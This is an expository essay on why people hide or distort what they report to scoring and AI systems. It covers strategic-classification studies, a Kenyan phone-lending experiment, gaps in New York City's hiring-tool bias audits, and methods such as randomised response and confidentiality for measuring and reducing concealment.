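Borrowers' behaviour seems to have depended on what they thought investors expected. Those with a low prediction believed that an investor who had seen it and still invested expected little back. They believed much the same when human experts had made the prediction, but repaid 12.03 instead of 9.13. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers saw investing despite a low prediction from human experts as a greater act of trust, and felt they should reward it.

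### Unequal ability to manipulate

Strategic reporting distorts a ranking when people differ in how easily they can change what the assessor sees. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model people who differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging, and in their gaming ability. As the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action.

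As a simplified example, suppose applicants' natural test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the points they gain from coaching vary independently with a standard deviation of 5. The variances are the squares of these figures, 100 and 25, so natural differences account for 80% of the variance in final scores. If higher stakes lead everyone to double the points they gain from coaching, the variance from coaching rises to 100 and the share from natural differences falls to 50%, which testing more applicants would not reverse.

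Frankel and Kartik also find that letting more people see someone's actions can make those actions less informative to the people who could already see them. A health questionnaire might therefore become less useful to a clinic once an employer or immigration agency can read it.

#### Who bears the cost

In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) used a purely theoretical model to study what happens when manipulation is harder for one group than another. To illustrate the difficulty, suppose students who would score 60 or more without coaching deserve a college place. Coaching can add up to 10 points for richer students and up to 4 for poorer ones, and the college must use one threshold for everyone.

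| College's threshold | Lowest honest score that gets in, richer students | Lowest honest score that gets in, poorer students |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 54 | 60 |
| 66 | 56 | 62 |
| 70 | 60 | 66 |

If a college sets its admission threshold at 70, it judges richer students correctly but excludes poorer ones with honest scores of 60 to 65. Lowering the threshold to 64 corrects this for poorer students but admits richer ones who don't deserve a place, and at 66 the college makes both mistakes. Hu and colleagues found this pattern in their model. The scores also mislead anyone who later trains a model on them, because a recorded 66 can stand for less preparation in a richer student than in a poorer one.

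Paying for the poorer students' coaching can make the college's decisions more accurate, but Hu and colleagues found cases in which a subsidy left both groups worse off because the assessor changed its rule in response. In many of these cases, the assessor and both groups would all have preferred that nobody could manipulate their features.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* measures what a rule costs the people it ought to accept. It defines the social burden as:

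average of (lowest cost of getting accepted), over everyone who deserves acceptance

Suppose that the more a change to a record improves how someone looks, the more money or effort it takes. An assessor can then be more accurate than it would be using the best rule for honest applicants, but only by increasing the burden on applicants. Under the conditions the researchers studied, this burden falls more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and the gap widens as the assessor becomes more accurate. The researchers illustrated this with American credit score data, but had to assume how much money or effort people needed to change their scores.

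Common fairness measures can miss this gap. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) also used credit score data and found that rules that met standard definitions of fairness still put a higher burden on African-American people. Accepting almost equal shares of each group did not equalise the burden. Separate thresholds for each group could equalise it, but an assessor often can't lawfully use them.

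In all these models, people want the assessor to accept them, and those with more resources distort their records more. The pattern may be reversed in mental health or child protection, where the people with the most to lose may hide the most, like group B in the earlier example. An analyst who assumed that the advantaged group always has less reliable data would then correct the records in the wrong direction.

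#### When manipulation is useful information

Some assessors want to know how well people can manipulate an assessment. An employer hiring a grant writer, for example, may value an applicant who can work out what a reader wants and supply it. In Frankel and Kartik's model, higher stakes would make this employer's test more informative about an applicant's ability to game it, but less informative about how the applicant behaves when nobody is watching.

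Concealment can be informative too. If a patient's ratings fall to just below the threshold after every follow-up call, a clinician might reasonably ask about the calls. The clinician needs a record of earlier answers to notice this pattern, and the patient may simply have improved.

### People who know they are training an AI

People may change their behaviour because they know it will become training data, even when nobody is assessing them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the bargaining experiments mentioned earlier. Participants played the "ultimatum game", in which they decided whether to accept splits of money offered by another person or an AI. Rejecting an offer meant giving up money. According to WashU, each of the five experiments had about 200 to 300 participants, bargaining over $1 to $6.

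People who knew that their choices would train an AI held out for fairer offers to teach it to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves. When they returned to play again, they still did this, even after learning that their choices would no longer train anything. A developer therefore couldn't restore their usual behaviour just by announcing that the training had ended.

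Mentioning AI training may not be enough to produce this change. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, but most chose not to read the explanation of how it would use them. Those who agreed without reading behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers. A long explanation had much the same effect as a short one. Participants chose whether to read it, so those who did may already have cared more about fairness. Either way, the data mix two kinds of behaviour, and a developer who doesn't record who read the explanation can't separate them.

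Participants in the bargaining experiments risked a few dollars and faced no judgement, so the experiments can't show how patients would react to learning that a clinic will train a model on their answers. Patients might take more care to be accurate, or they might leave out more.

*AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence on people who withdraw. In 2020 the photography site Unsplash released 25,000 nature-themed images for purposes that included training commercial AI. Contributors whose work was in the release left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about 40%. Contributors with several images in the release reacted almost twice as strongly as those with one.

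New uploads from affected contributors were also about 30% less novel, and variety fell by about 5%. Peukert and colleagues estimate that releasing the whole catalogue in this way would have halved the supply of new images. The main motive seems to have been economic, since professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how patients or benefit claimants would behave. The study does show that people who withdraw can change the content of training data as well as its quantity.

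### Measured and modelled damage

There is good evidence of distorted records in working systems, including Colombia's poverty census, Indonesia's national survey and American deployment forms. None of these systems used AI, and none of the studies trained a model on the records to measure how much the distortion worsened it. The Unsplash study measured changes in the supply of images but relied on other research to estimate their effect on an AI's output.

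Evidence about damage to models comes mostly from simulated behaviour. The lending and credit simulations described here, like the earlier tests of strategic and truthful classifiers, assume how people respond or how burdensome responding is for them. Bauer and Gill observed real people and a real model, but in a laboratory game. The study of the Army's suicide-risk model didn't estimate how much better the model would have performed with honest answers.

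A more direct test would train the same model twice, once on official answers and once on more candid answers from the same people, then compare both versions' predictions with independently recorded outcomes. Welsh and colleagues' study of depression screening already used such paired answers. Adding later medical records to data like these could show how much concealment reduces a model's accuracy.

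## Can audits detect what people have hidden?

An audit can detect concealment only if it uses information from a source other than the answers it is checking. If the auditor treats those answers as true, a system can appear to work perfectly for a group even when it misses most of the group's members.

New York City requires employers to check whether their hiring software favours applicants of a particular race or sex. But many applicants don't give their race or sex, and the city's rules leave them out of the calculations. Complaints are a poor backup, because people who have hidden something have reasons not to draw attention to it. Other methods, such as anonymous surveys and comparisons with independent records, can show roughly how much a group is hiding.

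### A perfect score for both groups

In the earlier example of two equally vulnerable groups, 100 of the 500 people in each group were at risk. In group A, 80 of those 100 said so, but in group B only 20 did. Suppose a clinic flags everyone who answers "yes", and an auditor checks the flags against the same answers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 80 | 20 |
| At risk, according to their answers | 80 | 20 |
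| Detection rate in the audit | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy in the audit | 100% | 100% |
| Truly at risk | 100 | 100 |
| True detection rate | 80% | 20% |
| True accuracy | 96% | 84% |

The audit also finds no false alarms in either group, so the system passes any fairness check that compares error rates. A check that compares how often the clinic flags people would show a difference, 16% in group A and 4% in group B. But judging by people's answers, those are also the percentages of each group at risk, so the auditor would probably consider the difference justified.

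In general:

true detection rate = *r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *m*

Here *r* is the share of at-risk people who disclose their risk, *d* is the detection rate among them, and *m* is the detection rate among those who conceal it. The audit measures only *d*. In this example *d* is 100% and *m* is 0%, so the true detection rate equals *r*.

An audit of this kind can even favour the worse of two systems. Suppose a second system also uses hospital records and flags 24 of the 80 people in group B who hid their risk. Its true detection rate for group B is 44%, more than twice that of the first system. But all 24 answered "no", so the auditor counts them as false alarms and concludes that 24 of the system's 44 flags in group B were wrong.

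Drift checks, which compare new data with the data used to train a model, have a similar weakness. If people conceal as much as they did when the training data were collected, the concealment doesn't show up as a change. In the earlier retraining example, the clinic's predictions settled at an exact match with patients' answers, while a third of the patients with suicidal thoughts were hiding those thoughts.

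A drift check might detect a rise in concealment, but it can't identify the cause. Suppose the number of people in group A who answer "yes" falls from 80 to 40 after a rumour that the clinic shares its records. Reported need across both groups falls from 100 people to 60, although 200 are still at risk. If the clinic had just started a prevention programme, its managers could easily mistake the drop for a success. They would have more reason to doubt this if emergency admissions, which don't depend on the questionnaire, stayed the same.

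### Hiring audits in New York City

Bias audits of hiring software depend on a different kind of self-report, because the auditor needs to know each applicant's race and sex. New York City's Local Law 144 is a well-documented example. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has been responsible for enforcing it since July 2023. The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to score or classify applicants, if the employer gives the result enough weight.

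According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers can't use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. An employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor must be independent of both the employer and the tool's maker.

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the share of that group the tool selects by the share for the most selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Auditors make these comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

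American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. DCWP's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) says that the law doesn't require employers to act on an audit's results, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

#### Applicants of unknown race or sex

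Auditors must state how many people had an unknown race or sex, but they leave those people out of the required calculations. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. According to a note, the tool also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race, about 9% of the total.

Those 250 people could change the result. Suppose 60 of them were Black and the tool selected 15 of those 60. It would then have selected 185 of 450 Black applicants, or 41%, and the impact ratio would fall just below 0.8.

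Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated how far missing data could move such results. If *x* applicants are of unknown race, and the tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, then the group's selection rate must lie between these limits:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The lower limit applies if everyone of unknown race belongs to the group and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit applies if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them all. If all 250 people in the city's example were of unknown race, the impact ratio for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, with the rate for White applicants held fixed.

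Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, spent more than a year searching for published audits. They found 116, of which 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Several lacked this information for well over half of applicants. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it didn't know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants.

Most of the published impact ratios were above 0.8. Where an audit gave the number of people with missing information, the researchers found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all of those people belonged to one group. They considered this unlikely. When they assumed instead that these people had the same mix of races and sexes as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. These percentages show how little the audits can rule out, but they don't measure how many tools discriminate.

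Applicants may strategically leave out their race because they fear discrimination. But some employers never ask for it, and others keep inconsistent records. The published figures combine all these cases.

DCWP doesn't allow auditors to guess an applicant's missing race or sex, or to infer it with software. This respects the wishes of applicants who chose not to say, and avoids errors such as guessing the wrong race from a surname. If there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data" instead. The city sets no requirements for how to produce it. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of audit reports used test data, including some with randomly generated scores, which can't show how a tool treats real applicants.

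They recommend that auditors also report how often a tool selects people who didn't disclose their race or sex. This doesn't require identifying anyone's group, and it narrows the range of possible results. If the tool selected 120 of the 250 people in the city's example, the lowest possible impact ratio for Black applicants would rise from 0.51 to 0.63, and the highest would fall from 1.27 to 1.10.

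Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits of models that predicted outcomes such as income and employment from American survey data. Each audit recommended one of five ways to train or adjust a model. Hiding some or all of the information on race and sex changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete information but different random choices and samples changed it in 53.8%. Tomar hid the information only when building the models, and always used the true race and sex to compare their results. The findings therefore offer limited reassurance about audits in New York, where auditors often lack this information for the comparison itself.

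Even complete information on race and sex wouldn't show whether applicants had answered honestly. The required calculations compare how often a tool selects each group, and don't test whether it selects the best applicants. They also don't cover disability, so an applicant who hides a disability from an AI interviewer isn't counted as disabled in the audit either.

#### What reviewers found

Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues found them for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. *Null Compliance* (2024) criticises how much discretion the law gives employers. An employer can decide that its tool doesn't count, for example because a person has enough say in the decision, so a missing audit doesn't prove that it broke the law. Colleges had the same problem with applicants who withheld test scores, because they couldn't tell whether an applicant had a low score or none.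 Employers' discretion also makes the published audits an unreliable sample, because an employer that expects a poor result has more reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Gerchick and colleagues report that auditors told the researchers they had trouble getting the data they needed.

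In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. The city had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

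These concerned matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the employer had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm performs bias audits under the law (*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources, but it agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Commissioner Mayuga had earlier told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

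The law was still in effect in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) reviewed it alongside newer rules elsewhere. Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, reports that the agency has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement could lead more employers to publish audits, but auditors still wouldn't learn how applicants of unknown race or sex had fared unless the city also changed the required calculations.

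### Why complaints don't fill the gap

Officials can also learn about errors from people who complain or appeal. By September 2024 the city had received no complaints about Local Law 144, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). In June 2025 Mayuga said the number of complaints was still not significant.

Widespread satisfaction is only one of several possible explanations. Applicants often don't know that AI screened them or why an employer rejected them. An employer can give the required notice on a general careers page, without mentioning a particular job. DCWP nevertheless asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool and explain the suspected violation.

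Some complaints may also have been lost. DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

People who have concealed something have further reasons to stay silent. An applicant who hid a disability may have to reveal it to complain that a tool treated disabled people unfairly. A benefits claimant who didn't mention a motorcycle may not want an official to review the claim, even if the official made a different mistake. A patient who denied having suicidal thoughts and received no call got the result they wanted. A mother who never approached a service has no decision to appeal.

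This can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a welfare office wrongly refuses 50 people in each of two groups. In one group 20 people appeal successfully, but in the other, where people are more afraid of officials, only 2 do. Judging by successful appeals, the office would appear to make ten times as many mistakes with the first group. If people in the second group also hide more in their applications, an auditor who checks those applications against appeals will be missing information about the same people in both.

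No one knows how often this happens in New York. The Comptroller recommended that the city research why it received so few complaints, but DCWP declined.

### How to measure what people hide

Auditors need a source of information that people have less reason or less ability to distort. Four methods can provide one, at different costs.

#### Anonymous surveys

An organisation can ask the same questions anonymously and compare the results with its official records, as Warner and colleagues did in one US Army brigade. In the two-group example, 4% of group B were at risk according to their official answers. If 15% of the same people admitted being at risk in an anonymous survey, the clinic could estimate that nearly three-quarters of them had hidden it officially.

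Even this estimate would be below the true rate of 20%, because some people would still be too ashamed to answer honestly. The people who agree to take part may also differ from those who don't. To compare groups, the survey has to ask people which group they belong to, and those in small groups may worry that someone could identify them.

Anonymity has a more serious drawback when the subject is suicide. If 75 people in group B report that they are in danger, the clinic can't contact any of them to offer help.

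#### Independent records

Auditors can find individual discrepancies by comparing people's answers with other records. Nevin, for example, matched American service members' answers about mental health care to their medical diagnoses. In Mexico, officials used home visits to check what applicants for aid had said about their possessions. Visits are expensive, but an agency can visit a random sample and use the results to estimate how common false answers are among everyone else.

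Medical records are less useful for finding people who have hidden an illness from every doctor. A discrepancy between the records and a person's answers doesn't prove deceit, since the person may have misunderstood the question or forgotten something, or the record may be wrong.

Linking records can also increase the concealment it is meant to measure. Immigrants who feared data sharing between Medicaid and immigration enforcement had reason to avoid the programme, and patients might react similarly if a clinic began checking their answers against other agencies' files. Asking for consent reduces this risk, but people with something to hide may be the least likely to agree.

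#### Repeated questions

A service that regularly asks the same question can look for answers that contradict each other. This takes little effort and can identify people staff might want to speak to. It works best for facts that can't change, such as a past suicide attempt. At the children's hospital described earlier, comparing answers across visits revealed many such contradictions, though sometimes the first answer was wrong.

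Changes in current symptoms are harder to interpret, because a person who reports distress in March and none in April may have recovered. Repeating the questions also lets people learn which answers lead to a phone call, and someone who gives the same false answer every time will look consistent.

#### Randomised response

In a randomised response survey, chance hides the meaning of each person's answer. Each person tosses a coin without showing anyone the result. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly. If π is the true share of people with the sensitive trait, the expected share of "yes" answers is:

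*P* = 0.5 + 0.5π, so π = 2*P* − 1

If 60% say "yes", the true rate is 20%. Among 1,000 people, about 500 get heads and say "yes" automatically. The other 100 "yes" answers come from the 500 who got tails, and 100 is 20% of 500. Researchers used the same arithmetic in the Zurich coin-tossing experiment to estimate how much people had lied.

A "yes" reveals little about the person who gives it. In this example, 200 of the 600 people who say "yes" have the trait, so a person who says "yes" has only a one in three chance of having it. The protection is incomplete, because a "yes" raises that chance from one in five, and a "no" shows that the person doesn't have the trait, provided they followed the instructions.

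The coin also adds a lot of random error. With a true rate of 20% and a sample of 1,000 from a large population, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The survey would need six times as many people to be as precise.

People must also understand the instructions and trust them. Someone who gets heads may refuse to say "yes" to a question about suicide or drug use. If one in ten people who get heads says "no", the share of "yes" answers falls from 60% to 55%. This lowers the estimated rate from 20% to 10%, an error that a larger sample wouldn't correct.

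If everyone followed the instructions, though, the method could expose the problem that the first audit missed. Suppose the clinic surveyed all 500 people in each group. Given the randomness of the coins, it would expect to estimate that between about 12% and 28% of either group was at risk. That range includes the officially reported rate of 16% for group A, so the survey might not reveal any concealment there, but the whole range is far above the 4% reported for group B.

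The auditor could then recalculate the detection rates. An estimate of 20% would mean 100 people at risk in each group, giving the correct rates of 80% for group A and 20% for group B. Across the expected range of estimates, the detection rate would be at least 57% for group A and at most 33% for group B. The clinic would know it was missing most of the people at risk in group B, but it still wouldn't know which people to call.

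## What leads people to report more fully?

A clinic that knows it is missing people at risk still has to give them a reason to speak. Anonymous surveys suggest that many would report more if an honest answer couldn't hurt them, but a clinic needs to know who people are to treat them. There are other ways to make honesty safer, though the evidence for most is indirect.

Assessors can also keep their scoring rule secret or design it to withstand manipulation. A large experiment in Kenya found that a manipulation-resistant rule lost less accuracy when people knew how it worked. This protects the assessor's decisions but doesn't make anyone more candid.

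### A scoring rule that allows for manipulation

Many Kenyans borrow money through phone apps that use machine learning to score applicants by how they use their phones. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight described an experiment that imitated these apps. They updated the analysis in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). They cite a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for months, worked out its rule and took $30,000 in a day.

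For the experiment, 1,557 people in Nairobi installed an app that recorded their phone use and paid them weekly rewards. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to traits it predicted with a formula fitted by machine learning. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that the person was a high earner. The researchers knew people's incomes from an enrolment survey.

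Participants could make extra calls to earn more, but they couldn't enter a false number of calls, so the experiment is about changed behaviour rather than false answers.

The researchers built what they call a "strategy-robust" rule in four steps:

1. They recorded each person's usual phone use in weeks when no reward depended on it.
2. In other weeks they offered randomly chosen payments for changing a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. People's responses showed how hard each behaviour was to manipulate.
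3. They used these estimates to predict how people would behave under any possible rule.
4. They searched for the rule that would be most accurate after people had changed their behaviour.

The model assumes that each further change takes more effort than the last. Changing a behaviour by *d* actions costs ½*cd*², where *c* measures how hard that behaviour is to manipulate. If a rule pays β cents per action, a person stops when the effort of one more action, *cd*, equals β. This gives:

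new behaviour = usual behaviour + β / *c*

The researchers estimated *c* at about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A reward of half a cent per action would therefore lead a typical person to send about 14 more texts a week but make only one more call.

With a single behaviour, the strategy-robust method chooses a fixed payment α and a reward β to minimise:

average of (correct payment − α − β × new behaviour)²

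A standard method uses people's usual behaviour in this formula, as if the reward would change nothing.

If everyone sent 14 extra texts, the app could subtract the same amount from every payment. But people differed in their ability to manipulate their phone use, and those at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy as those at the 10th. A high text count can therefore reflect either a person's usual habits or skill at gaming the app, the problem Frankel and Kartik described. For this reason, the strategy-robust rule for income deducted about 0.1 cents for each text sent, down from about 0.4 cents.

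#### What disclosure cost

In the final stage, the researchers randomly assigned people to the standard or the strategy-robust rule. Some learned only which trait the app was meant to detect. Others saw the formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviour. In an example from an online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), people received 200 shillings, plus 5 for every 10 calls they made, with deductions for texts.

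The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid and what it should have paid, across all the traits tested. The measure gives extra weight to large errors.

| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Usual behaviour, no rewards | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rewards, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rewards, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Switching to the strategy-robust rule and disclosing it would result in an error only 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule. In the 2020 analysis, which covered fewer traits, these figures were 23% and 8%. The newer estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 11% to 34% and 1% to 18%.

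The strategy-robust rule was about 2% less accurate than the standard rule when nobody had a reason to manipulate it. When both rules were public, its error was 11% lower than the standard rule's. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference for income alone was not.

None of the rules was very accurate. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. The researchers also limited each rule to three features so that participants could understand it, but a lender's rule may use many more.

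People who didn't know the rule often guessed wrong. When it was secret, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what the rule rewarded, whereas 75% went in the rewarded direction when it was public. Most of the individual changes were not statistically significant, but the pattern helps explain why secrecy protected the standard rule in the short term.

Retraining was a less reliable solution, since in simulations a standard rule came close to the strategy-robust one after about four rounds and then got worse. An assessor that can't run experiments might instead ask people how they think others would respond to rewards. Guesses from 171 people correlated only loosely (0.30) with the measured difficulty of each behaviour. In simulations, a rule built from these guesses still captured most of the improvement for income, but it didn't help for intelligence.

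This approach would be harder to apply to a questionnaire. If people can falsify an answer with almost no effort, and some are more willing to do so than others, the method will give that answer little weight. A clinic might end up ignoring its question about suicidal thoughts. The method also needs correct labels for training, and a clinic may have no equivalent of the enrolment survey.

### How much of the rule to reveal

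The Kenyan results give assessors some reason to keep an ordinary rule secret. But the Kenyan study compared only secrecy and full disclosure. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues found in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) that revealing part of a rule can sometimes work better than either.

Suppose an employer tests programmers on one of ten topics. Skilled candidates need a day to revise each topic, while unskilled ones need four days to memorise it. Nobody passes without preparing, and everyone thinks the job is worth six days of work.

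| What the employer announces | Skilled candidates | Unskilled candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Don't prepare, and fail | Don't prepare, and fail |
| Two topics, one of which will come up | Revise both, and pass | Don't prepare, and fail |
| The exact topic | Revise it, and pass | Memorise it, and pass |

If the employer announces no topics, a day's revision gives a skilled candidate a one in ten chance of a job that is worth six days' revision to them, so revising isn't worthwhile. If the employer announces two topics, revising becomes worthwhile for skilled candidates. It still isn't worthwhile for unskilled candidates, who would have to revise for four days to get a one in two chance, which is worth three days, or for eight days to be certain of a job worth six.

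To choose the best announcement, the employer needs to know how hard it is for candidates to prepare and what they already believe about the test. Cohen and colleagues proved that finding the best partial disclosure is NP-hard when those beliefs can take any form, but they gave efficient methods for some simple cases. They didn't test these theoretical results on real applicants.

Secrecy can also backfire when an assessor keeps changing its rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, as a student might by looking at a college's previous admission cut-offs.

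In Shao and colleagues' model, hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much weight people give to older rules. If γ is 0.8, the multiplier is about five. In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number of different true records that people can make look identical.

People who have no chance of passing leave their records alone when they know the rule. If they have to guess it, they may alter their records without any benefit, and the assessor can no longer tell what kind of applicant it misjudged. These results are worst cases in a mathematical model, so they don't show how often secrecy causes harm. The model also assumes that past rules become public, so it doesn't apply to a rule that never does.

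Organisations may keep a rule secret on the grounds that people would game it, a claim outsiders can't easily check. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* argues that regulators and courts shouldn't accept such claims at face value, because secrecy can also hide bias or poor design. It proposes disclosure in stages and to different audiences. Organisations would first publish error rates and outcomes for each group, which don't help anyone game the rule. Large differences between groups would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation could try to rebut.

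Staged disclosure avoids an all-or-nothing choice, but it starts from error rates that concealment can distort. In the earlier audit example, the clinic's recorded accuracy was perfect for both groups, though the difference in how often it flagged people in each group might still have raised questions.

Lakhiwal and colleagues' interviews and Protte and Djawadi's card-drawing experiment suggest that explaining a rule can sometimes make people more honest. But a frightened patient may care more about what a clinic will do with the answers than about how it adds them up.

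### Making honest answers safer

The new mother in the earlier example valued treatment at 40 points and saw a child protection inquiry as a loss of 300, so she kept quiet once she put the chance of an inquiry at 10%. The table uses invented figures for each remedy to show what could change her mind.

| Change | Expected benefit | Expected loss, including embarrassment | Does she disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
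| None | 20 | 33 | No |
| A chatbot removes her embarrassment | 20 | 30 | No |
| Human review lowers her estimate of an inquiry to 5% | 20 | 18 | Yes |
| Limits on sharing lower it to 2% | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| The clinic raises her chance of treatment from 50% to 90% | 36 | 33 | Yes |

Better treatment can therefore encourage disclosure even if the risk stays the same. Consistent with this, some young Australians told McGillivray and colleagues that they had disclosed suicidal thoughts because an earlier conversation had helped.

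#### Anonymity and confidentiality

Anonymity has the largest measured effect. Soldiers in one US Army brigade made about four times as many reports of suicidal thoughts when their answers were anonymous than when they were named. But anonymity is more useful for measuring a problem than for triage.

Confidentiality lets the assessor know who someone is while limiting who else finds out. In the 2017 study of Army screening, soldiers reported suicidal thoughts to identified researchers about three times as often as they did in the Army's own assessment. This suggests that people will tell some identified recipients more than others, although the questions also differed.

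#### Limits on reuse

Legal limits on reuse can stop an answer given for one purpose from harming the person who gave it elsewhere. *I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) describes American rules under which only five factors can affect a health insurance premium: location, age, tobacco use, type of plan and whether it covers dependants. A customer with diabetes therefore can't get a lower premium by hiding the condition, though a smoker still has a reason to hide smoking. The rules also make insurers less accurate in matching premiums to expected treatment costs.

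The best evidence on data sharing comes from Medicaid, which removed a protection when it began sharing records with immigration enforcement. Fear may explain part of the later fall in Californian enrolment, but enrolment figures measure whether people avoid the programme, not how honestly they answer questions. The figures also don't show how many people would return if the government restored the protection, since they might expect another reversal.

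Limits on reuse also have drawbacks for the agencies that lose access to the data. If Medicaid stopped sharing records, it might make more wrong payments, unless it could verify eligibility without passing addresses to immigration officers.

#### Separating help from enforcement

An organisation can go further by having one group of people provide help and another investigate. A parent could then ask for food or treatment from a service that didn't routinely report to child protection. Many of the parents and professionals in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops distrusted child protection agencies, which suggests that help from an independent service might be more welcome, though the workshops didn't test this.

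The French pilots' survey also supports this, since just over half said they would report symptoms if their careers were safe. Respondents may overestimate how open they would be, and a regulator can't guarantee the career of a pilot who is unfit to fly.

Keeping records separate can make a risk model less accurate by removing data it would otherwise use. But if sharing drug treatment records makes parents avoid treatment, the records become less complete and families lose the help. An agency would need to measure both effects to know whether sharing improves its predictions overall.

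#### Human review before a penalty

Human review could reassure people who fear that software will act on a single answer. For example, before losing any money, a claimant whose form mentions a car could explain to an official that it no longer runs. Review takes staff time, and reviewers can overrule correct decisions as well as incorrect ones.

There is little evidence that human review makes people more honest. In Goergen and colleagues' experiments, promising that a human would make the final decision only partly stopped participants from presenting themselves as more analytical. The participants faced no penalty. A human reviewer may not reassure people who mainly fear officials. American soldiers, airline pilots and poor mothers hid information from systems in which people already made the decisions.

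These protections work only if people believe in them. Many of Knorr and Ammerman's participants feared drastic intervention even after the procedure was explained in detail. A clinic could publish how often each outcome follows a disclosure. Such figures might be more convincing than a general assurance, but they would reassure people only if the outcomes they feared were rare.

### When an answer requires action

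A clinic can't promise to do nothing when a patient is about to attempt suicide, and a child protection service can't ignore a child in immediate danger. Complete confidentiality could leave someone without help that would have saved their life. If an organisation promised complete confidentiality and then broke that promise, other people would also have a reason to keep quiet.

The first response to a disclosure can still be milder than the one people fear. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients in serious danger, 20 would disclose if every disclosure led to an emergency visit, and the visits would protect all 20. If a clinician phoned first, 60 would disclose. Phoning first would protect more people as long as it worked for more than a third of those 60.

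An important objection to this comparison is that the 20 patients who would have disclosed under the stricter policy might be the ones in most danger, and some might have needed the emergency visit. A clinic can reduce this risk by having the clinician send help when the call suggests the patient urgently needs it. The clinic should tell patients about this exception in advance, even though some will disclose less because of it.

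If the clinic tells patients that a rating of 3 out of 5 leads to a call, those who want to avoid the call can choose 2. The clinic could instead describe what may happen after a high rating without giving the number, but patients might then imagine a lower threshold or a harsher response than the real one, and hide even mild thoughts. Which choice is better depends on how many people already know the threshold and how badly others misjudge it.

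### Asking better questions

Some people leave things out because nobody asks, as some of the young Australians and the applicants with visual impairments reported. Adding a question is much easier than changing how an agency uses the answer.

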